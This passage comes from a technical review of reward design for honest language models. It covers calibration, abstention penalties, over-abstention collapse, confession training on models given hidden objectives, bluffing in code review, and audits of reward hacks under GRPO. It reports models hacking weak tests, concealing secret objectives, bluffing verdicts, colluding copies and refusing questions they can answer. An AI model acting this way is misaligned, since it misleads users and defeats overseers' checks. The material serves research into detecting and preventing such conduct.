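| Rewarded for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence. The model rewarded only for correct answers got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the error only to 0.34, so changing the reward made much more difference than changing the prompt.

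However, a model that is right 62% of the time could achieve a low calibration error by reporting 62% confidence on every question, which wouldn't help the user distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Such reports would have an average squared error of about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model, so the trained model's confidence carried some information about which answers were right, but not much. On unfamiliar datasets, it also gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

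These figures compare the model's stated confidence with an answer key, not with its beliefs, but the reward gave the model no incentive to withhold a better estimate.

### When "I don't know" is the best answer

Many users would rather have an answer or an admission of ignorance than a probability. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*. An attempt with probability *p* of being right is worth

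*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, the trainer should therefore charge *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject doubtful cases.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual way of grading models sets *L* to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes stating the threshold and the penalty in each question, as some human exams do.

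In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this proposal on four leading models of late 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple remedy for made-up answers, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions mentioned no penalty and only accuracy counted, the remedy lowered every model's score (GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42). When the questions stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the remedy raised every model's score (GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30). Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

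Kalai and colleagues expressed the rule as a reward of 1 for a correct answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for an error. This gives the same incentives as the penalty, and the same updates in GRPO, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group.

The abstention rule is also closely related to the reward of Damani and colleagues. Suppose a model answers and states its confidence, and the trainer then draws *t* at random between 0 and 1. If the confidence exceeds *t*, the model receives 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Otherwise the model counts as abstaining and receives *t*. Averaged over all values of *t*, this reward is exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward, plus a constant. Their reward therefore trains a model to decide when to abstain at every threshold, rather than only at the one set by a fixed penalty.

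### What an abstention reward did in training

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group of two samples, one wrong and one abstaining, this reward leads GRPO to reinforce the abstention. If both samples earned −1, GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with access to retrieved documents, and varied the reward for abstaining. The table also gives the confidence above which answering should, in theory, have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

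| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rose with the threshold, as the theory predicts. With a reward of 0, the share of wrong answers fell by more than half and the share of correct answers rose. The model also learned something about the limits of its knowledge. On questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest incorrectly.

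Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. They measure truthfulness as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which rose from 5.3 to 37.2. But this measure also scores abstaining as 0, so it favours the model trained on the same values. For a user who weighs wrong answers three times as heavily as correct ones, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores higher, at 3.1 against −1.6 for the model trained with 0.

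The grader mattered as much as the reward. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to grade answers. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. Such checks tend to reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which makes answering look riskier than it is. The training method also mattered, as DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, raised truthfulness only to 6.8.

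### Models that abstain too much

The threshold describes what a rational agent would do, but several papers from 2026 report that training can make models abstain more often than it implies. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 to questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset, without retrieved documents. After training, Llama abstained on 53.6% of them and Qwen on 83.0%. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 44.5% to about 5%, but its correct answers also fell, from 23.0% to 11.9%.

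Much of this abstention may be rational. Before training, Qwen was right on only about a third of the questions it tried, so it should often abstain at a threshold of 50%. Some of the correct answers it gave up would also have been lucky guesses. But Gao and colleagues found that abstention could take over early in training. Most of the groups of samples that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups always push the model towards abstaining. Once every sample abstains, they all earn the same reward and learning stops.

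Their remedy first trains the model mainly to answer correctly. It then rewards abstention only on questions where every sampled attempt failed. If one sample is correct, abstaining receives the same penalty as a wrong answer. On NaturalQuestions, Llama answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed reward. If a correct answer earns one point, the remedy scores higher than the fixed reward when a wrong answer loses one point, but lower when it loses three. The remedy can also reward guessing. With eight samples, a question that the model gets right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and the model is then penalised for abstaining.

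Other proposals adjust the reward for abstaining during training. *TIAR* (2026) sets it at 1 when all attempts at a question fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. Abstaining still has the higher expected reward only when the chance of success is below 50%, but the incentives on either side of that point are stronger. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies models that search for information over several steps and can refuse much more easily than they can search. It lowers the reward for refusing whenever the model refuses more often than its estimated ability justifies.

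*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can make a model abstain even on questions it knows. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4.5. The expected reward for answering is then 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, so a rational agent would answer only the easy ones. But if one internal signal controls the model's willingness to answer both kinds, the large losses on hard questions also make it less willing to answer easy ones.

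Training then has difficulty restoring that willingness. If the model answers with probability *P*, a small change in the logit for answering changes *P* in proportion to *P*(1 − *P*). This factor is 0.25 when *P* is 0.5 and about 0.001 when *P* is 0.001. It scales both the reward gradient towards answering and the KL penalty's gradient towards the original model, so both shrink as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so training appears to be working.

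Che and colleagues found that a penalty for false answers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to decline questions it could answer. They tested it on 500 questions that it got right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of choosing to answer them fell from almost 1 to less than 0.01. In a comparison run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed near 1. If its refusals are read as "I don't know", the penalty taught the model to make false claims of ignorance. A model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

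GRPO adds another distortion. If three of the four samples in a group abstain, the fourth receives a value of +1.73 if it is correct and −1.73 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. When answers are rare, the effective threshold for answering is therefore 50%, whatever threshold the trainer intended.

The collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average, which may explain why Wei and colleagues avoided it. Before training, their model was right on 53% of the questions it answered, enough to gain points on average when a wrong answer loses 1 point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the figures were about 41% for Llama and 34% for Qwen.

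Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question in training, rewarding correctness and accurate confidence, and applying the threshold only after training. Correctness should carry more weight than in Damani and colleagues' reward, which has an expected value of *p*² and so gives almost no incentive to improve when *p*, the chance of a correct answer, is near 0. With this approach, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and the share of questions it answered from 47% to about 80%. Che and colleagues read confidence from the model's activations, so their experiments do not show that the same training would work for confidence stated in words.

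### Questions without an answer key

All of these rewards need someone to establish what is true, but many questions, such as whether an explanation is clear, will never have an answer key. Peer prediction replaces the key with another person's report. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005).

Suppose half of all explanations are clear, and two raters each identify whether an explanation is clear correctly 80% of the time. A rater who finds an explanation clear should expect the other to call it clear with probability 0.68. A rater who finds it unclear should expect this with probability 0.32. The judge converts each rater's report into the corresponding forecast of the other's report and pays for that forecast using the Brier score. If the other rater is honest, a rater who found the explanation clear earns 0.78 on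 average for saying so and 0.65 for saying the opposite. Each rater therefore does best by reporting honestly when the other does.

But two raters who always say "clear" earn about 0.90 each without reading anything. They don't need to conspire, because once one rater says "clear" for more than about 26% of the explanations that seem unclear, the other does best by always saying "clear".

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) proposed a correction that pays raters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts the agreement between their reports on different items. Honest raters in the example agree 68% of the time on the same explanation and 50% on different ones, so their score is 0.18. Raters who always say "clear" agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. They could still earn money by agreeing to call every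 long explanation clear, because length varies between items and both raters can see it.

Dražen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) has each respondent answer a question and predict how others will answer. Respondents earn more for accurate predictions, and each answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. If 40% of people say "yes" and the mean prediction was 25%, "yes" earns 0.47. If 60% say "no" and the mean prediction was 74%, "no" earns −0.21. "Yes" earns more, despite being less popular, because it is more common than people predicted.

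This works because people who hold an opinion tend to take it as evidence that others share it. They therefore expect the rest of the population to underestimate how common it is, so their own answer has the best chance, in their view, of being surprisingly common. Prelec proves that honesty is then an equilibrium in a large population, if everyone has the same prior beliefs and treats their own opinion as evidence in the same way. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected payment for answers, but some give the same payment. For example, if everyone swaps "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, every answer is false but the scores don't change.

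These risks are greater for language models. Copies of one model share its mistakes, so rewarding them for agreeing may reinforce those mistakes. Reinforcement learning can also teach the copies a shared habit that earns more reward, even if they never communicate. Mixing in questions with known answers would catch a habit of lying about everything, but not one that appears only on questions that nobody can check.

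### Reports about one's own conduct

A model that has cheated on a task often has better evidence of it than its trainer does. Law enforcers have the same problem with polluters and tax evaders. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analyse the effects of lower penalties for offenders who report themselves.

Suppose inspectors catch one polluter in ten and fine those they catch 1,000 each. A polluter who stays silent expects to pay 100, so all polluters will prefer to report themselves if the fine for doing so is slightly less than 100. Polluting still costs them almost as much as before, so the policy barely weakens deterrence. The inspectors also save money because they don't need to investigate people who have confessed. The reduced fine has to match the risk of being caught, because nobody would confess if it were 500, and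 a full amnesty would remove the deterrent.

The same arithmetic applies to a model. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for cheating undetected, −4 for being caught and 0 for trying honestly and failing. If the trainer catches 10% of cheating, silent cheating has an average reward of 0.5. The reward for confessing would have to be higher than that to induce a confession, which would make cheating and then confessing better than failing honestly. If the trainer catches 25%, the average reward for silent cheating falls to −0.25. The trainer can then set the reward for confessing at −0.1, which is better than staying silent but still worse than failing honestly. Leniency therefore reduces the work of finding cheats, but the trainer still has to be able to catch enough of them without a confession.

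Reinforcement learning also cannot reward confessions that a model never makes. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) produced confessions through supervised training instead. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. In all 770 examples, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the wrong answers as well as the admissions so that it would learn to admit its own mistakes.

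They then tested the model on four much longer tasks, in which its instructions gave it a hidden objective and told it not to reveal it. In one task it had to book conference visitors only on American Airlines flights, even when other airlines were much cheaper. In another it secretly shared the user's location with an outside email address. The original model never admitted to a hidden objective when questioned. The trained model nearly always did, and it confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. On a measure that combines missed objectives with false confessions, training raised the score from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

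Getting the details was harder. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details and questioned the model ten times about each task. Depending on the task, 28% to 100% of the details appeared in at least half of the interrogations. Giving the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning made no difference in three of the four tasks.

The transfer from school questions to secret instructions is striking, but the hidden objectives were written in the model's prompt, and the model confessed to having them whether or not it had carried them out. The experiment therefore does not show that a model would reveal a goal it had acquired in training. The model also pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before, as one would expect from Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, because nothing in the training made misconduct less rewarding. If a trainer later penalized the model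 for what it confessed, the model could learn to stop confessing.

### Rewarding models for reporting flawed tests

An untested proposal from 2026 would encourage models to report a problem before they exploit it. Many training tasks contain flaws that let a model pass without solving the task. For example, a coding task might accept any program that prints the expected output. The proposal gives models a way to report such flaws and rewards a confirmed report slightly more than a pass. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a confirmed report earns 1.1, a model does better by reporting the flaw than by exploiting it, even when the trainer would never have detected the cheating.

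The model has to support its report by describing the flaw and submitting two almost identical solutions. Both should fail, but one passes because it exploits the flaw. Other models check this evidence, and a human confirms any report they accept. This makes it harder to get a false report accepted than if the model only had to claim that a flaw exists.

A model could still gain from false reports, because the proposal treats an occasional rejected report mildly and lets the model try the task again without the option to report. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of solving a hard task, and the judges mistakenly accept 2% of false reports. Trying a false report first raises its expected reward by about 0.02, because a rejection carries no penalty. A penalty slightly above 0.02 would remove the incentive, but it would also discourage reports from models that have found a real flaw but aren't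 sure they can prove it.

To detect both kinds of error, the trainer would plant test cases among the ordinary tasks. Some would be tasks the trainer is confident are secure, so a model that reports a flaw in them is probably over-reporting. Others would contain a known flaw, and a model that exploits it without reporting it would receive a severe penalty. The planted cases would need to look like ordinary tasks, since a model that recognised them could learn to report honestly only on those cases. The scheme also trains models to look for ways to cheat, and a less honest model or user could use that skill.

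## When claims can be checked only in part: bluffing and audits

Tests can show that a computer program is wrong but not that it is right, so a model that reviews code can prove only one of its two possible verdicts. If it calls a program buggy, it can supply a counterexample as a certificate, and the trainer can run the program on that input to confirm that it fails. If it calls the program correct, the trainer can only search for errors and may miss them. Rewarding that verdict invites bluffing, which means making an unsupported claim because it will be rewarded without a check.

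Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff. The model receives a reward of *b* for declaring a program "correct", whether or not that is true. For declaring it "buggy", the model receives *r* if its counterexample works and nothing if it fails. When the program has a bug, bluffing always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate at producing counterexamples.

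### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

Suppose GRPO samples *n* answers about one buggy program, and *k* of them are bluffs. The attempts earn *pr* on average, so the expected average of the group is

[*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*] / *n*.

Subtracting this from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives

- (*n* − *k*)/*n* × (*b* − *pr*) for a bluff, and
- *k*/*n* × (*pr* − *b*) for an attempt.

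The number of bluffs in the group affects the size of these values but not their signs. Training favours attempts on average if *pr*/*b* is above 1 and bluffs if it is below 1. With *p* = 0.77 and *b* = 1, *r* must exceed about 1.30 for training to favour attempts. If *r* is only 1.2, the average reward for an attempt is 0.924. In a group with two bluffs and six attempts, each bluff then has an expected value of +0.057 and each attempt −0.019, so training discourages a model from reporting bugs that it can prove more than three times out of four. The comparison has the same form as the confidence threshold for abstention, except that the guaranteed reward goes to the bluff instead of to an admission of ignorance.

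Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, but Bottman and Oblomkov only subtract the average. They calculate that dividing as well would lower the threshold for one of their models to about *r* = *b*, or *pr*/*b* = 0.77. When every attempt in a group succeeds and *r* is only slightly above *b*, the rewards differ very little, and dividing by that small spread makes the group push the model strongly towards attempting. They did not train any models this way to test the prediction.

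### The pull of correct programs

The training set also contains correct programs, and reinforcing the verdict "correct" on them makes the model more likely to give it on buggy programs too. If the model calls a particular program buggy with probability *h*, the expected push from that program's group is proportional to *h*(1 − *h*) times the difference in average reward between "buggy" and "correct". The factor *h*(1 − *h*) shrinks towards zero as the model settles on one verdict, as in the collapse that Che and colleagues describe.

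On a buggy program, the difference in reward is *pr* − *b*. On a correct one it is −*b*, since no counterexample can work. Let *W*ₜ be the sum of *h*(1 − *h*) over the buggy programs and *W*ₒ the sum over the correct ones. Let *s* be the effect of an update on a correct program on the verdict for a buggy one, relative to the effect of an update on another buggy program. Training makes the model more honest about buggy programs if

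*W*ₜ(*p̃r* − *b*) − *sW*ₒ*b* > 0,

where *p̃* is the success rate averaged with the weights *h*(1 − *h*). Dividing by *W*ₜ*b* gives

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *sW*ₒ/*W*ₜ.

In tasks where a wrong "buggy" costs some other amount *c* instead of *b*, κ is multiplied by *c*/*b*.

Bottman and Oblomkov estimated *s* at 0.89 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, by comparing the directions in which the two kinds of program would move the model's weights. This makes κ about 0.92. The weighted success rate was also lower than the plain one (0.67 against 0.735). In terms of the plain rate, *pr*/*b* must therefore be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step, twice what the simple comparison suggests.

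The formula assumes each update is small and uses averages in place of the effects between individual programs. It gives the direction of one training step, not the final result of a run. As the model settles on a consistent verdict for correct programs, *W*ₒ shrinks and κ falls towards zero, so the simple comparison with 1 matters more later in training.

### Seven tests of the threshold

Most of the experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem lists facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. A proof certifies that it does, and a complete list of everything that follows certifies that it does not. Although both verdicts have certificates, Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately give a reward of 0.6 for an unproved claim that the goal follows, so that this claim corresponds to "correct" in the code task. For the code task, they introduced single errors into short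 Python functions.

A third task uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Here the answer "I don't know" earns the guaranteed reward, so a model that always chooses it falsely claims ignorance instead of bluffing.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured *p* before reinforcement learning and then trained at values of *pr*/*b* on both sides of 1. They define honesty as the share of buggy programs, or of goals that don't follow, on which the model gives the true verdict. For the mathematics problems, it is the share that the model answers. A run survives if honesty is at least 60% at the end and collapses if it is at most 20%. The table gives the nearest values of *pr*/*b* at which every run collapsed and every run survived. "Sharpened" models were first trained in a phase that rewarded only valid certificates, which raised *p*.

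| Task and model | *p* before training | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | no collapse | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
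| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. Four of the intervals contain 1, and two lie entirely below it because some runs recovered from an unfavourable start. The tests are much better at ruling out a threshold far above 1 on Datalog than on code, where the interval runs from 0.95 to 2.00.

A more direct comparison kept the reward fixed and changed the model. With *r* at 1.39 times *b*, none of the original model's three runs survived on three-level proofs, where *pr*/*b* was 0.92. Sharpening the model raised *pr*/*b* to 1.07, and all three runs survived. The same reward can produce an honest model or a bluffing one, depending on how well the model can do the honest work. The higher success rate may not explain the whole difference, because sharpening had also settled the model's verdicts on the goals that do follow.

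Setting the penalty for wrong answers at four times the threshold value made the model say "I don't know" to at least 99% of new mathematics problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

### A checker against a lottery

A reward can sustain honesty by rewarding it enough from the start, or by giving the model a reason to improve until honesty is the better-rewarded choice. Bottman and Oblomkov separate these effects with a lottery. It gives an honest verdict a reward of *r* with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the certificate is valid. At the start of training, the lottery and a real checker give the same average reward. Later, a model that has learned to produce better certificates gets more reward from the checker but not from the lottery.

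In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checked runs survived, two were undecided and two collapsed, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. At *pr*/*b* = 0.95, honesty in all four checked runs first fell to lows between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. The four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. The checked models' success rate on new problems had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted *pr*/*b* above 1.

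A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only easy problems. To test for this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the attempts with the starting model's record on the same problems. By the end of training, attempts in the checked runs succeeded 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's. About 1 point of this increase came from easier problems and about 11 from better certificates.

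This is the clearest test so far of whether a reward allows real improvement in the sense of Miller and colleagues. The two rewards start out equal, but only one increases when the work gets better. The model improves at producing certificates, and honest verdicts return because that skill makes them the better-rewarded choice. A model that could not learn the skill would not return to honest verdicts in this way.

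The checker can improve only attempts that the model still makes, and below the threshold each step makes them rarer. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. At *pr*/*b* = 0.93, one of two checked runs survived, although both had been equally honest, with equally valid attempts, for the first 30 steps. They also simulated the race, fitting the simulation to runs further from the threshold. In the simulation, a checked run had no chance of surviving at 0.80, a 15–59% chance at 0.93 and a near-certain chance at 0.95, in line with the results.

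The prediction for the three-level proofs at 0.92, recorded before the runs finished, was that each of three checked runs had a 4–13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the checked runs survived, and all the lottery runs collapsed. The checked runs still ended 20–47% honest, with honesty rising slowly, compared with at most 0.2% under the lottery.

### The early dip and the cost of overpaying

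Because κ is large at first, a trainer may not be able to tell from early results which reward is better. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder called 66% of buggy programs buggy. With *pr*/*b* at 1.25, this fell to 26% after 10 steps and 0% after 30. With *pr*/*b* at 0.95, it fell to 22% and 0% at the same steps. By step 100, the first run had recovered to 39%, while the second remained at 0%.

The dip is milder on Datalog. On two-level proofs, checked runs at 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to 84–94%, then recovered to 94–98%.

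Bottman and Oblomkov then removed the correct programs from the coding model's training set, which set κ to zero. The dip disappeared, and the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy after 10 steps. By step 30, however, it called every correct program buggy too, because the training set no longer had any examples for which that verdict was wrong.

Paying too much for "buggy" has a similar effect, even when correct programs remain in the training set. The push towards "buggy" spreads to them, and above a certain ratio it outweighs the reward for calling them correct. This ceiling is

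*p̃r*/*b* = 1 + *W*ₒ*c*/(*s′W*ₜ*b*),

where *s′* measures how strongly updates on buggy programs affect verdicts on correct ones. For both coding models, it falls at a *pr*/*b* of about 2.2. Honesty about buggy programs rises from the first step only above about 2.1, so almost no ratio avoids both the dip and the ceiling.

| Model | *pr*/*b* | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
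|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | before training | 66% | 80% |
| | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| | 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | before training | 65% | 74% |
| | 2 | 66% | 78% |
| | 3 | 87% | 52% |

At 3, both models call about half of correct programs buggy. Anyone who measured honesty only on buggy programs would choose 3 over 2. On the test set, which has equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, Qwen2.5-Coder's overall accuracy is about 76% at 2 but 69% at 3, which is lower than before training.

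The ceiling also shows why a trainer can't simply stop rewarding "correct". If *b* were zero, no answer about a correct program would be rewarded, and the model would probably come to call every program buggy. On Datalog, where both verdicts have certificates, rewarding only certificates kept models 90–99.5% honest.

### Generous first, then less

A trainer who wants to use a reward below the starting model's threshold can begin with a higher one. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend training under a checker with *pr*/*b* above 1, measuring the model's new success rate, and cutting the reward once the improved model's *pr*/*b* would stay above 1 at the lower reward. By then the model's verdicts on the other kind of problem have also settled, so the model avoids the early dip.

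After 100 steps of training on two-level proofs at *pr*/*b* = 3, a model's success rate had risen to 0.866. The reward was then cut to a level that would have given the original model a *pr*/*b* of 0.95, but the trained model's higher success rate gave it a *pr*/*b* of 1.06. Over the next 100 steps, the model stayed between 89% and 99% honest. Bluffs reappeared, rose to about 8% of answers on problems where bluffing was possible, and then declined.

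They repeated the experiment with a lottery in the generous phase. That model stayed honest while the pay was high, but its success rate did not rise. After the reward was cut to the same level as in the original experiment, with a checker in place, the model's honesty rate fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. Generous pay without a check therefore kept the model honest but did not build the skill that would keep it honest at lower pay.

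The schedule made a larger difference on three-level proofs, with sharpening as the generous phase. The generously trained model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. Models trained at the same reward from the start fell to 4–15% honest and ended at 20–47%. These tests used one generously trained model at each proof depth, and none involved code.

### What a collapsed model still represents

The results so far concern true and false verdicts, but a false verdict is dishonest only if the model believes otherwise. To look for such beliefs, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to a model's activations before reinforcement learning. The probe learned to distinguish goals that follow from goals that don't. They then applied it, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed into claiming that nearly every goal follows.

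The probe's accuracy, measured by AUROC, was 0.92–0.99 in the collapsed models. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen goal that follows than to one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The models still represented the difference between the two kinds of problem, even though they gave the same verdict on both.

The probe's ranking suggests that rewarding false statements changes only what a model says, not what it believes, and Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models are bluffing. But the scores of goals that don't follow had also moved towards those of goals that do. With its original cutoff, the probe now classified 55–98% of the goals that don't follow as following, as the models themselves did. If the cutoff marks what a model believes, many of its beliefs had changed. The ranking shows that information about the truth remained available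 inside the model, which is weaker evidence of bluffing than showing that the model considered its own answer false.

All these experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and at most 200 training steps. Each code result comes from a single run, as do many of the points used to locate the thresholds. Much larger models may learn to produce certificates faster, or may find ways to satisfy the checker that these models did not find.

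### Why a weak check needs audits

A counterexample check is reliable because it runs the program. Many automatic checks are weaker and accept some wrong answers, and a reliable check takes too much work to run on every answer. The trainer can then audit some of the answers that pass the weak check.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the weak check's own results cannot replace audits. Suppose the weak check accepts the same answers in two cases, but all of them are right in one case and some are wrong in the other. It gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same records. No monitor that sees only these records can tell the cases apart, and no correction based only on them can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing the number of right answers. The proof covers every pattern of errors consistent with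 the weak check, so a trainer who already knows something about the likely errors may do better. Audits provide that kind of knowledge, and Moya and colleagues show that a correction based on them works if it outweighs the weak check's tendency to reinforce errors.

Models of strategic classification can also include audits. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) considers an applicant who can qualify for a loan by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6 or by faking an asset report at a cost of 0.2. The loan is worth 1 to the applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than succeeding. If the lender catches 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes the report. If the lender catches 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

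The switch comes at a detection rate of 20%. Auditing beyond that rate would deter nobody else in this example, and real audits sometimes accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore advise auditing just enough to make faking unprofitable. In their model, agents respond only to the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss, so rare audits with severe penalties can deter as well as frequent audits with mild ones.

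The best audit policy can be hard to find when there are many agents. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds a simple optimal policy when everyone above a threshold receives the benefit. But even with only two agents, determining whether any audit policy can make them report truthfully is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution.

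### What to pay a caught hack

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) test audits in GRPO. They call an answer a hack if it passes a weak check but fails a strong one, so a hack is in effect a false claim to have solved the problem. On LeetCode programming problems, the model can write its own test function, which the weak check then runs. In Countdown-Code, the model has to reach a target number using given numbers, and it can change the target in its solution file.

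Suppose a passing answer earns *a*, the trainer audits a randomly chosen share *q* of passing answers, and the trainer wants hacks to earn *c* on average. The payment for a caught hack should then be

*a* + (*c* − *a*)/*q*.

An uncaught hack still earns *a*, so the expected payment is

(1 − *q*)*a* + *q*[*a* + (*c* − *a*)/*q*] = *c*.

With *a* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.1, the reward for a caught hack is −8. On average, nine of every ten hacks get a reward of 1 and one gets −8, so the mean reward is 0.1. If GRPO only subtracts the group's average, the expected update is the same as if the trainer had audited everything and given each hack a reward of 0.1.

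But the reward for a hack is very noisy around this average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. GRPO also limits the effect of a very large penalty, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which the penalty itself increases. In a group of eight, no answer can receive a value below about −2.47, so a penalty of −8,000 would have little more effect than −8.

Li and colleagues give an example from Countdown-Code, where a pass earns 1.2, an ordinary failure earns 0.2 and a caught hack earns −5.94. If a group contains four hacks and four honest failures, and the audit catches one hack, that hack receives a value of −2.42. The three uncaught hacks each receive +0.59 and the failures only +0.17, so training still favours the uncaught hacks over the failures.

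A moderate fixed penalty avoids these extremes. Li and colleagues recommend setting the reward for a caught hack as far below that of an ordinary failure as the reward for a pass is above it. In their LeetCode setup, a pass scores 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so a caught hack should score −2.5. Suppose a group contains four hacks and twelve failures. Without an audit, the hacks score as passes, and subtracting the group average gives each hack +2.25 and each failure −0.75. If an audit catches all four hacks and scores them 0.5, like ordinary failures, every answer ends up at zero and the group provides no training signal. If they score −2.5 instead, each hack ends up at −2.25 and each failure at +0.75, exactly reversing the values without an audit.

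### Which answers to audit

A hack gains most when few other answers in its group pass. In a group of 16, standard GRPO gives a hack an advantage of 2.56 if only two answers pass, but 0.56 if twelve do. Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they have checked a fixed share of all passing answers. They prove that, under certain conditions on how hacks are distributed, this order is the best of its kind for reducing the total push towards hacks in a single training step.

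Qwen3-4B was trained on LeetCode for 40 steps, starting when about a quarter of its answers were hacks. Ranges in the table cover three runs, and single percentages come from one run.

| Answers audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps | Strong checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 0 |
| A third of passes, chosen singly at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% | about 2,650 |
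| A third of passes, in random groups | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% | about 2,580 |
| A third of passes, in groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.0–0.2% | about 1,350 |
| Eight groups per step with fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| Eight groups per step with fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |
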